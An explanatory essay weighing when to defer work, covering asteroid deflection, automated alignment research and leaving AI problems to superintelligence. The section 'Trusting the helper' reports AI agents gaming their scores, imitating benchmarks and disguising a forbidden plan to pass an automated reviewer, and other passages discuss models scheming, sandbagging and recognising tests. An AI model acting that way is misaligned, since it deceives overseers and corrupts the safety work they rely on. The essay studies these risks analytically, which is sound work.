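Founders Pledge, which runs the Patient Philanthropy Fund, thinks Sagan overstated the danger. Its essay *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* (an SSSB is a "small solar system body", such as an asteroid or comet) says asteroids make poor weapons. Armies usually want to take territory or destroy particular targets. An asteroid would take months or longer to arrive, by which time the dispute might be over, and a state able to redirect one could build other weapons of mass destruction more cheaply.

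The essay also claims that defence has the advantage, because a defender only needs to make the asteroid miss, while an attacker has to hit the Earth, or one country on it. The defender may also be able to push the asteroid away again. In December 2024, 80,000 Hours revised its profile on space governance, which had cited Sagan's concern, to reflect these arguments.

The point about aiming is a good reply to the claim that anyone who can deflect an asteroid can almost as easily direct one. The argument from military usefulness is weaker, because Sagan and Ostro worried more about fanatics than generals. Founders Pledge agrees that this may be its weakest objection, since the Soviet Union built biological weapons of doubtful military use and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted mass death. Pushing the asteroid away again also requires having a system ready, which Sagan and Ostro advised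 against.

Ord still thinks that a self-inflicted impact, though extremely unlikely, may be a bigger risk than a natural one. He and Founders Pledge can both be right, because a one-in-a-million yearly chance of misuse would be low enough for most donors to ignore but ten times too high to justify a standing system in the second row of the table.

### Testing without deploying

Others thought that waiting for a real threat was a mistake. Rusty Schweickart, a former Apollo astronaut, chaired the B612 Foundation, which, as The Space Review reported, aimed to change an asteroid's orbit in a controlled way by 2015. *Threat Mitigation: The Asteroid Tugboat*, a proposal for a spacecraft that would push an asteroid slowly, says that any method must be tested before people rely on it. It also points out that governments may have to decide before anyone knows where the asteroid would land. If a slow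 push failed halfway, the asteroid could hit a country that had been in no danger. In an interview that Space Daily carried, Schweickart warned of extreme controversy if governments wait for a specific threat before they agree on rules for deflection.

NASA carried out the first test in September 2022, when its Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a spacecraft of about 570 kilograms into Dimorphos, a 160-metre asteroid that orbits a larger one, Didymos. Before the crash, Dimorphos took 11 hours and 55 minutes to complete an orbit. *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact* (Thomas, Naidu and Scheirich, 2023) reports that the impact shortened this by 33 minutes, give or take one. The spacecraft's momentum alone would have shortened it by about 7 minutes. The rest came from rock that flew off the surface and pushed the asteroid the other way, much as exhaust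 pushes a rocket.

Scientists had expected this effect but could not predict its size. They measure it by dividing the momentum the asteroid gained by the momentum the spacecraft brought. *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (2025) puts this ratio between 2.2 and 4.9, depending on the density of Dimorphos. The European probe Hera should narrow the range by measuring the asteroid's mass. Military Aerospace's *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026) reports that the Hera team presented its first findings in November 2026. Hera's pictures show a crater across the whole width of Dimorphos and one flattened side, according to the Russian report *Зонд Hera приблизлся к астероиду Диморф и показал новые детальные снимки* (2026).

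*Hera probe gets 1st good look at asteroid system* (2026) reports that the impact changed the speed of Dimorphos by about 2.7 millimetres per second. That change would shift a lone asteroid of the same size by about 85 kilometres a year if it were moving in a straight line. On a nearly circular orbit round the Sun, the shift is about three times as large because the push also changes how long each orbit takes. Moving the asteroid by the Earth's radius, 6,400 kilometres, would take about 25 years.

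An asteroid 1.5 kilometres wide has roughly 800 times the volume of Dimorphos, and DART would shift it by only about 3 kilometres in ten years. The spacecraft is therefore far from being able to prevent an impact that threatens civilisation, or to cause one. Sagan and Ostro said their warning applied to every method of deflection, but a small spacecraft is much less worrying than a stock of nuclear explosives.

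DART's planners also chose a safe target. *Predictions for the Dynamical States of the Didymos System* (2022) describes simulations, run before the spacecraft arrived, which showed that the crash could not send Didymos towards the Earth. Other asteroids need more care. Boley and Byers (2021), in *Precautionary Planetary Defence*, discuss Apophis, which will pass close to the Earth in 2029. Along its path there are many "keyholes", small regions of space where the Earth's gravity would put it on course for a later impact. A spacecraft that hit Apophis by accident could nudge it into one.

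### Eight weeks with 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. A month later, astronomers gave it a 1.2% chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) alerts the United Nations when the chance of an impact passes 1%, and 2024 YR4 led to its first formal warning, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026).

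The odds rose to 3.1% on 18 February, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. They fell to 1.5% the next day and 0.28% the day after, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), dated 24 February, gives odds of 0.004%.

ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) explains that the estimated chance of an impact usually rises before it falls. Astronomers start with a long strip of places where the asteroid could be on the day it might hit. If the Earth covers a hundredth of the strip, the chance of an impact is about 1%. If new observations shorten the strip to a third of its length and the Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to 3%. Further observations usually shorten the strip until it no longer includes the Earth, and the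 chance drops to almost nothing. Rising odds are therefore often a poor reason to launch a mission, because a few more nights of observation may show, for very little money, that the asteroid will miss.

The answer could easily have taken longer. After early April 2025, the asteroid would be too faint for telescopes on Earth to see until 2028. If the odds of an impact had still been 3% that April, governments would have had to start a mission that would probably prove unnecessary, or wait three years and have only about four left before the possible impact. The James Webb Space Telescope, however, saw it again in February 2026, in some of the faintest observations anyone has made of an asteroid. These ruled out a remaining 4.3% chance that it would hit the Moon (NASA, 2026).

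### Do the conditions for waiting hold?

If a large asteroid already in the catalogue had a dangerous orbit, astronomers would probably know decades ahead. That would leave time after that to build a defence, and for a small push to gradually move the asteroid far off its original path.

Later people would also have strong reason to act, because the danger would threaten them directly and on a known date. The response to 2024 YR4 suggests that institutions would notice such a threat, but nobody had to pay for a mission or choose which country to put at risk. That asteroid is also only about 61 metres wide (Farnocchia, 2026, *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*).

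The third condition, that later work can replace work done now, holds better for building defences than for testing them. Engineers with decades of warning could build a better system than today's, but they could not speed up an experiment that has to cross the Solar System. Hera reached Dimorphos four years after DART did, and spent two of those years in flight. A few early tests on safe targets are therefore worth doing, and they don't require keeping a system ready.

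The fourth condition is high confidence that the deadline is late. In 1994, the odds of an impact, 1 in 5,000 a century, would have met this condition without any search. But if an asteroid had been on course to hit, there might have been no time to act. Waiting was already sensible, and the search also made it safe, because people who wait will now probably discover their mistake decades before the impact. Waiting for information helps only if the information arrives before the loss, and ensuring that it would required paying for telescopes.

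### Comets and late discoveries

None of this works for long-period comets, which fall towards the Sun from far beyond the outermost planet. Astronomers can't list them in advance and may get only a few months' warning. Sagan and Ostro thought that comets might account for as much as a quarter of the serious impact risk. If so, they pose a risk of 1 in 20,000 a century, several times the risk from the large asteroids that astronomers have yet to find.

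There may therefore be too little time to act against a comet once it is found, but that doesn't mean governments should build a defence now. Sagan and Ostro judged that an adequate defence was beyond the world's means and would bring even less acceptable dangers. They hoped that detectors far from the Sun would one day give earlier warning.

Asteroids that astronomers find late are a more manageable problem, because most of them are small. If 2024 YR4 responded to a crash as Dimorphos did, a spacecraft like DART could move it by the Earth's radius in about a year and a half. This makes a fair case for keeping one or two such spacecraft ready, which would save the years of construction and add little to the danger that Sagan and Ostro feared. (The main technical worry is that the asteroid might break up.)

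A better search would reduce the need for defences. NASA's NEO Surveyor, the first space telescope designed to look for dangerous asteroids, will detect their heat, so it can find dark objects and look closer to the Sun than telescopes on the ground can. It is due to search for at least five years. In 2005 Congress gave NASA the task of tracking such objects, but the telescope will launch no earlier than September 2027. NASA (2026) reported progress on its sunshade in October 2026.

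## Leaving alignment research to AI systems

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. People who want to put off the hardest work on it mostly expect AI systems to do that work, whereas a government that puts off building an asteroid defence can hire ordinary engineers when the defence is needed. In 2014 there were few safety researchers, and they couldn't experiment on the systems they worried about. Once AI can do research, a company could run thousands of copies of a model for a few dollars an hour each, and the copies could experiment on the systems that need aligning, or at least on the versions just before them.

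Research would then be cheaper (premise 3 of the deferral argument) and better informed (premise 2). MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of drug discovery rests on the same reasoning. But clinical trials show whether a new drug works, even if no one trusts the software that proposed it. A method for aligning superintelligence couldn't be tested both safely and conclusively, because if it fails there may be no second attempt.

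### From Superalignment to the automated researcher

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI admitted that it had no way to control a superintelligent system. Its training methods relied on people to judge what a model did, and people can't reliably judge systems much smarter than themselves. The team therefore aimed to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of computing power to have it align superintelligence in stages.

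In the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike gave a target date of mid-2027 and said OpenAI had committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. He had argued the year before that judging a proposed solution should be easier than inventing one. If so, people could direct the automated researcher without being able to solve the problem themselves.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and he went to work on alignment at Anthropic.

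OpenAI still plans to use AI for alignment research, but alignment no longer comes first, as it did in the 2023 plan. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, which would work on making models more capable as well as on alignment. The company gives help with alignment as one reason to build the system, and says it can't assume that safety will keep pace with capabilities. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) gives a similar reason for automating alignment research, so that it can keep up as AI begins to build itself. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear such self-improvement, although some people hope it will produce a breakthrough in alignment.

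Both companies still have people doing alignment research. The work they are leaving to AI is mainly aligning systems that people can no longer supervise, which nobody knows how to do.

### Carlsmith's analysis

In his essay *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls automated alignment research the most important use of AI for safety. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he examines how it could go wrong. The intermediate goal is an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human researchers and that people can trust enough to use. Such a system may be much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence, and could then help build one.

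To trust an AI's alignment research, people need to be able to evaluate it. They can examine the output, as an engineer tests a bridge by loading it, or the process that produced it, as a town might trust a bridge because it knows how the builder works. Examining an AI's process means studying how the system behaves and how its training shaped it. Both approaches are harder if the AI is scheming, or only pretending to share its designers' goals, because it could sabotage the research or deliberately underperform.

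*Can we safely automate alignment research* separates work that experiments or formal proofs can check from conceptual work, where neither helps much. Conceptual work includes deciding what counts as an aligned system and whether a safety argument will still hold for an AI unlike any that exists. Carlsmith would automate the checkable work first and do a huge amount of it. Some of that work would improve the methods for supervising AI, seeing what happens inside it, and predicting how it will behave in new situations. Those methods would then help people automate the conceptual work safely.

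He thinks the plan has a real chance of working but could fail in many ways. It requires two successive delays, because the empirical work has to wait for better AI and the conceptual work has to wait for the empirical results.

### Ten faults that tests can measure

Alignment research has progressed quickly where results can be checked. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults to correct. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). Chen and Kirchner were both at Anthropic, Chen as a fellow, and the agents ran on its model Claude Opus 4.8.

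For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour, and see the model's scores on three to five standard tests. It could also read what the other agents had tried. A method's overall score was the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that it closed on each test, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. The rules excluded methods that damaged the model's general abilities or copied answers from a stronger model.

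For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's performance on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, to propose methods for seven of the faults. The researchers wrote 30 proposals and could spend up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven faults, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had one attempt and never saw a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. For that reason, Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. A researcher who could run 150 experiments might do much better.

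An agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding its training runs, and a researcher cost $150, so an hour of a researcher's pay would cover about 37 hours of an agent's work. Agents that started from a human proposal did no better in 30 runs than agents that chose their own direction in another 30.

One experiment was close to the companies' plan for one generation of AI to align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full training. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were only two points apart on a common index of capability, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen with a large gap.

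An earlier Anthropic experiment tested agents on how a weak model can teach a stronger one, a related problem that also came with a score. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the agents recovered 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers recovered 23%.

### Two questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent on research questions that had no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The answers weren't public, so the agent couldn't look them up. The agent ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who had spent months on the same question then reviewed the agent's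 paper as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 overall and the other 1. The agents had proposed sensible directions, close to those of the original authors, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They got AI reviews of their drafts dozens of times, and no review recommended acceptance, but they responded mostly by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

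The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a small sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software for running agents, and saw nearly all the same failures. Companies have released stronger models since, so the result may not last.

Both studies used Opus 4.8, so the better results in Chen and colleagues' study don't come from a better model. The most likely explanation is that their agents could find out within an hour or so whether an idea had worked. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer, and did so badly. That study tested AI research in general, but the conceptual part of alignment research requires the same kind of judgement.

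### What the companies report about themselves

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of its research staff. But people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out unclear cases. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

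Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes an R&D Automation Index, which rates research tasks from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works alone). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. It had not reached AL5 in any area.

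The companies produced these figures themselves, partly by using AI to do the measuring. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a staff survey that was too small and too loosely worded to show much about risk.

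METR later examined Anthropic from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. So outsiders still have to take much of this on trust.

### Trusting the helper

The plan can look circular, because an AI must be aligned before anyone can rely on it to work out alignment. Its defenders reply that the first AI needs to be only about as capable as a person, a level at which people can still check its work. That AI would then help align a slightly stronger successor, and so on.

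In a long chain of successors, each handover must be very reliable. If alignment has a 95% chance of surviving each handover, it has only about a 60% chance of surviving ten. But a well-meaning system might repair faults it inherited. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, imagines a system that cares enough about being aligned, and is honest enough with itself, to keep correcting itself toward alignment. He warns that it would be hard to know whether a system had started out close enough to aligned for this to work.

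The agents in Chen and colleagues' study sometimes cheated. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted the same method in case it scored higher by chance. Others built training data that imitated the benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past an automated reviewer. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. That is encouraging, but the count includes only what the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. An agent more focused on its score might try harder.

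### Work that is hard to check

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that even if AI systems aren't scheming, leaving alignment research to them could produce safety assessments that are convincing but catastrophically misleading. They distinguish this from research that finds no solution, where people know they have failed and can hold back the next system. If the research contains errors that nobody has spotted, people will go ahead with confidence.

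Suppose AI agents conclude that a new model is honest because it passed 10,000 tests, but the model had learned to recognise when it was being tested. Adding more agents may not help. If five independent reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing an error, all five will miss it only about 0.03% of the time. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all five may miss it nearly 20% of the time. People may not catch it either. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* notes that people already miss errors in models' output, and that early successes could make them complacent.

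A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* on the forum LessWrong thinks that capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful, may be easier to automate than alignment research. Success in capabilities research can eventually be measured by revenue or by the production of chips and electricity, and a company whose new model disappoints can try again. In alignment research, the final judge is a person who may be mistaken, and some failures are permanent. If the reader is right, no amount of effort on automating alignment research will remove this difference in difficulty.

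Carlsmith proposes using the research that can be checked to improve the methods of checking. Defenders of the plan can add that human research has the same problem, since MIRI's theorists also worked for years without a way to test whether their theory would matter. That is true, but their field had years to argue about a few dozen papers. Thousands of AI agents could produce as many in an afternoon, and a company racing its competitors would have to decide quickly whether to believe the results.

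Cotton-Barratt thinks that automating conceptual research well would come close to solving the whole problem, since the same systems could then prepare the rest of the work and judge how much to trust it. He sees automated experiments, and automated work on making particular systems safer, mainly as ways to avoid catastrophe until then. They could give people more time to make conceptual progress, which would still be needed.

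### How much would get done in time

Unlike in most other cases for waiting, the same progress brings both the better tool and the deadline, and the time between useful AI and dangerous AI may be short. Zvi reports in *AI #193* that Anthropic's revised prospectus for its public share offering says the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. A company may also use its automated researchers mostly to build stronger AI. In one week in July 2026, Anthropic gave about 6% of its research computing power to safety, or 12% counting only the part that AI was directing. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative, and computing power is an imperfect measure because some safety research needs little of it.

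Suppose that when AI first becomes useful, it can do as much research in a year as 20,000 people, and that this rate doubles every six months. After T years it will have done about 14,427 × (4ᵀ − 1) researcher-years of work. The table shows how much of this goes to alignment, assuming a researcher-year of AI work is as good as a person's.

| Share given to alignment | Danger comes after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
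|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 900 | 2,600 | 13,000 |
| 12% | 1,700 | 5,200 | 26,000 |
| 30% | 4,300 | 13,000 | 65,000 |

The field had about 1,100 people working full-time in 2025, so the smallest figure equals less than a year of their work and the largest equals nearly sixty years. Doubling the share doubles the total, but extending the period from one year to two multiplies the total by five, because most of the labour comes near the end.

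The share also affects the length of the period, because whatever goes to alignment isn't making AI more powerful. Suppose AI becomes dangerous after C researcher-years of capabilities research. If a share *s* of the labour goes to alignment, the alignment work done by then is

C × *s* ÷ (1 − *s*)

If C is 40,000, a 6% share for alignment gives about 2,600 researcher-years and a 50% share gives 40,000. At 50%, the company gets nearly sixteen times as much alignment research and, under the same growth assumptions, reaches the dangerous level only about four months later. If several companies are competing, though, the least careful may reach it first. The formula doesn't include the rate of growth, so if AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, only the division of labour matters, and a short period is no worse than a long one.

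They probably won't speed up equally. Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to appear only when an AI has worked on a task for days, so each experiment will take much longer than half an hour. People will also limit the pace. If a fifth of alignment research has to come from people, who choose the questions and check the answers, then 1,000 researchers can support at most 5,000 researcher-years of work a year, however many agents they have. Over two years the limit is 10,000, which is below every figure in the last column. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has already run into it, because Claude writes code faster than people can review it.

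Companies have some commercial reason to raise the share of work that goes to alignment. *Automated AI R and D and AI alignment* describes alignment as a prerequisite for deploying any system, and customers won't pay for a model that deceives them. But customers will put less pressure on a company to correct faults that appear only in much more powerful systems.

In August 2026, after OpenAI restricted work on its most capable model, the computing power it used for one kind of training on that model fell by 59% within a week. Other models took up about 85% of the difference. OpenAI expects computing power to shift to other uses whenever new controls limit one use. A company could therefore increase the share for alignment within days, but unless it decides to, the computing power will probably go to building other models. The Superalignment team's trouble getting what it needed suggests that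 a public promise may not be enough.

### Which human work to do first

Under this plan, work that agents already do cheaply loses the most value. Someone who spends 2026 adjusting training methods to improve a sycophancy score will probably see agents overtake her results soon. The same applies to reproducing other people's experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce about 20% of the results in one benchmark in 2024, and had mastered the benchmark fifteen months later. Cotton-Barratt sees little need for outsiders to speed up the automation of experiments, because companies need nearly the same abilities for capabilities research and will develop them anyway. This is one of the more convincing versions of premise 4, that others will do the work.

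It would be a mistake to stop all such work. If the useful period is very short, much of the alignment research that exists when it ends will be work people did before it began. Suppose people have done 5,000 researcher-years by the time AI takes over the research, and 12% of AI labour then goes to alignment. Under the 1/R rule, one more human researcher-year is worth about 4.6 times as much if the period lasts six months as if it lasts two years. Experiments also train the people who run them, and someone who has never run one will have trouble spotting what is wrong with an AI agent's experiment.

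Better tests gain the most value, because an agent that can make 150 attempts at a problem needs a score worth improving, and people will have to supply many of those scores. Each fault needs more than one test, since in Chen and colleagues' study the improvement didn't generalise when agents worked on a single benchmark. There are also no tests for faults that nobody has seen yet. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict new faults from those of earlier generations, and building tools that turn a few examples of a new fault into a realistic test.

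Cotton-Barratt points out that people might be better at training aligned systems than at measuring alignment. In that case, automated researchers that optimised for the best available measure of alignment could produce a worse system than its designers would have by following their own judgement.

Conceptual researchers can make their questions precise enough for an agent to work on, and say in advance what would count as an answer. Cotton-Barratt would also like people to collect good examples of conceptual research for training AI and design benchmarks for such research. Unpublished work is particularly useful for benchmarks, as Kirgis and colleagues showed, because an agent can't have seen the answer. Their method also needed reviewers who knew each question thoroughly and could spend days on a single paper. Such experts take years to train, so anyone who expects to need them in 2028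 should already be training them.

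## Leaving the other AI problems to an aligned superintelligence

If alignment research succeeds, whether people or AI systems do it, somebody will have a superintelligence that does what its designers intend. Many who expect this see little point in preparing for the other problems advanced AI may bring, such as cheap new weapons or a dictator whom nobody can remove. They would rather leave those problems to the superintelligence.

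MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this view in their paper for Forethought, though they reject it. The argument is that a misaligned superintelligence will take control from humanity, so nothing anyone did about the other problems will matter, while an aligned one can be used to solve them. In both cases, early work on anything except alignment would be wasted. They cite Yudkowsky and Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, as examples of people who treat the outcome as all-or-nothing.

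This is the deferral argument with two of its premises in their strongest form. The later tool is better than any researcher (premise 3), and somebody will use it regardless of what a donor does today (premise 4). The argument also applies to a great deal of work. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to bring about a century's worth of technological progress and hard decisions in less than ten years.

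### Early research that gets swamped

They accept the argument for some problems, including the search for new drugs. Suppose that people put 1,000 units of research a year into a problem until year 5, when AI takes over the research and does 100,000 units a year. The five years of human work come to 5,000 units, which the AI matches in 18 days. By year 10 the total is 505,000 units, and people have done about 1% of it.

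A donor who pays for an extra 1,000 units in the early years brings every later result forward by less than four days, but she can still do some good before year 5. If a drug takes 4,000 units of work to find, human researchers will find it at the end of year 4, about a year before an AI starting from nothing would, and patients will benefit during that year. Early work on a danger that can't arrive before year 10 lacks even this interim benefit.

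MacAskill and Moorhouse expect something close to a hundredfold jump. They estimate that when AI research effort matched human research effort, it would still be growing at least 25-fold a year, while human effort grows by less than 5% a year. At that rate, AI effort would reach a hundred times human effort about 17 months later.

Their example works better for finding drug candidates than for the rest of drug development. Elsewhere, they list drug development among the fields that AI will speed up less, because it depends on slow and expensive experiments. Work over the next five years to make clinical trials faster may therefore become more valuable, since many new candidates will need testing.

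They would also defer most work on nanotechnology and on technology that can shape people's preferences, because both will probably come late in the period of rapid progress. But they want at least a few people to become experts now, because these technologies could affect other problems and experts would notice sooner if either technology was going to matter earlier than expected.

### What the dilemma leaves out

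Both halves of the dilemma concern what happens once superintelligence exists. They assume that nothing decisive happens earlier, when AI is powerful enough to cause a crisis but not yet capable enough to resolve it.

Even a small chance of such a crisis makes a large difference. Suppose there is a 10% chance that events settle the problem in year 5, before any AI research is available. Under the 1/R rule, an extra unit of early work is worth 1/5,000 in that case and 1/505,000 otherwise:

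0.1 × 1/5,000 + 0.9 × 1/505,000 ≈ 1/46,000

This is eleven times the value it would have if help were certain to arrive in time, and 92% of it comes from the 10% chance that help arrives late.

A comment on the forum post *Which questions can't we punt* objects to treating expected help from AI as a "haircut", a percentage cut to the value of early work. The commenter argues that if nearly all the value lies in worlds where AI help comes too late, people should picture those worlds and choose work that would be useful in them, rather than carry on with the same work and count it as worth less. The commenter expects such worlds to look significantly worse. They may also be harder to influence. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends estimating separately, for each possible date of AGI, how likely that date is and how much a given strategy would achieve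 if AGI arrived then. The 10% case above dominates only if a unit of work does more good in it.

The half of the dilemma about misaligned AI is also weaker than it sounds, because misalignment makes other work pointless only if it is nearly certain. If there is a 30% chance that superintelligence takes over, other work loses 30% of its value, and the remaining 70% depends on what happens if superintelligence is aligned.

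One reader objects that the Forethought paper assumes people can align or control a superintelligence, and knows of no sound argument that they can. If they can't and somebody builds one anyway, preparing for life with an aligned superintelligence is useless. The only things worth doing would be to try to stop it from being built and to make the most of the time before it is.

### Problems that arrive first

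The order in which AI acquires abilities matters more than when it acquires them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI may well be able to disrupt public debate before anyone can use it to govern the systems doing the damage. Weapons could pose the same problem if AI makes new ones easier to design than to defend against. A superintelligence that arrives two years later can help people recover from the damage, but not if it is permanent. Where people can postpone the problem itself, as with the settlement of space, they can delay it until a superintelligence is available to help.

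Other problems come late but have an early window of opportunity. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and these norms may influence how many armed drones they build later. Once a norm exists, a government that wants to change it has to persuade or defy the others. But a norm offers less protection if governments can break it without being detected. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the ban on biological weapons and then ran an enormous secret programme to make them.

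Time lags are a more dependable reason to start early. If research speeds up tenfold and elections, courts and human learning don't, they become ten times slower relative to research. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by compressing the years since 1925 into a single decade. The Manhattan Project would begin three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if the Americans had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

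Some delays are required by law. In 2020 the FDA held its public meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly in part because the agency has to give 15 days' notice of such meetings. An adviser's intelligence, however great, doesn't shorten the notice period, but a legislature can change the rule before the next emergency.

Elections and appointments also have lags, so the politicians and chief executives in charge when superintelligence arrives will mostly be people whom voters and boards chose years before. They may not have time then to learn what they don't already know about AI.

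Waiting can also mean losing influence. Machine-learning researchers have some power over AI companies because the companies need them, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that these researchers form a union that refuses to work for irresponsible employers. Once AI can do the research, a company can ignore the threat, and superintelligence won't later restore the researchers' bargaining power.

### A bargain that depends on not knowing the winner

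Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to build superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that the United States and China promise each other that the winner will respect the loser's sovereignty and share the benefits. They say both countries would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything.

A guaranteed 20% of the world's resources and a 20% chance of all of them give the same average share, so the guarantee is better only if extra resources become less valuable the more one has. The first fifth of a far richer world would give a country security and every comfort it could think of, while the last fifth would add little. If the value of a share is its square root, a sure 20% is worth √0.2 ≈ 0.45, and a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2 × √1 = 0.2. A country with that chance should then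 prefer any guaranteed share above 4%, since √0.04 = 0.2.

The favourite also gains. With an 80% chance of winning, it should accept any guarantee above 64% of the world's resources. The two sides' minimums add up to 68%, which leaves 32% to bargain over. The table shows how this margin shrinks as the favourite's chance of winning rises.

| Chances of winning | Least the favourite should accept | Least the other should accept | Left to bargain over |
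|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% and 20% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% and 5% | 90% | 0.3% | 9.5% |
| 99% and 1% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |

Once the race to superintelligence is over, the winner has nothing to gain from an agreement to share, because it already has everything and would be worse off giving any of it away. The opportunity to reach such an agreement shrinks gradually before then, so an agreement that is difficult today could become impossible some time before anyone builds a superintelligence.

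By the same arithmetic, the bargain could fail now. If each country believes it has an 80% chance of winning, each will demand at least 64%, and no division will satisfy both. Under the square-root assumption, no deal is possible if both put their chances above about 71%. A government that wants supremacy for its own sake, or a group whose ideology calls for claiming every star, may not value extra resources less as it gains them, in which case a guaranteed share is no better than the gamble.

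Even if both sides want the deal, the winner has to keep its promise when nobody can force it to. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that credible commitments would be very hard to arrange, and hope that AI might help enforce them. For that to work, the enforcement technology has to arrive while it is still unclear which side will win.

They make a similar point about power within a country. Almost every American today would probably agree that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain that much power from AI, those people will have more reason and more means to resist limits on it.

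### Changing the help itself

Work done now can also change when AI help becomes available, what it is like and who gets it.

In the swamping example, making the AI useful for the problem three months sooner adds 25,000 units of research by any later date, as much as people would do in 25 years. People could do this by collecting data to train a specialised system, working out in advance exactly what to ask the AI, or removing obstacles to using it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that civil servants who do sensitive work in Britain and America can't easily use the best AI models available to the public. A government that takes a year to approve an AI adviser may go without one in the year it most needs advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest agreeing beforehand on an event that marks the start of the emergency, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Progress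 may come in steps so modest that governments would otherwise never agree that the emergency had begun.

Two equally intelligent advisers can give very different advice. One might flatter a president and help him hold on to office, while another would tell him he was wrong and refuse to help him break the law. AI companies describe how they want their systems to behave in documents called model specifications, then try to train the systems to behave that way. Some cases are hard to specify, such as how sure a system should be before it refuses a president's order that may violate the constitution. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* lists testing AI character first, and proposes an independent organisation that would hold companies to their own specifications.

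Such work may not last, since a company can rewrite its specification with every new model. Access to the best advice might also be limited to the heads of a few companies, or to one government. If so, an aligned superintelligence would solve the problems those people wanted solved.

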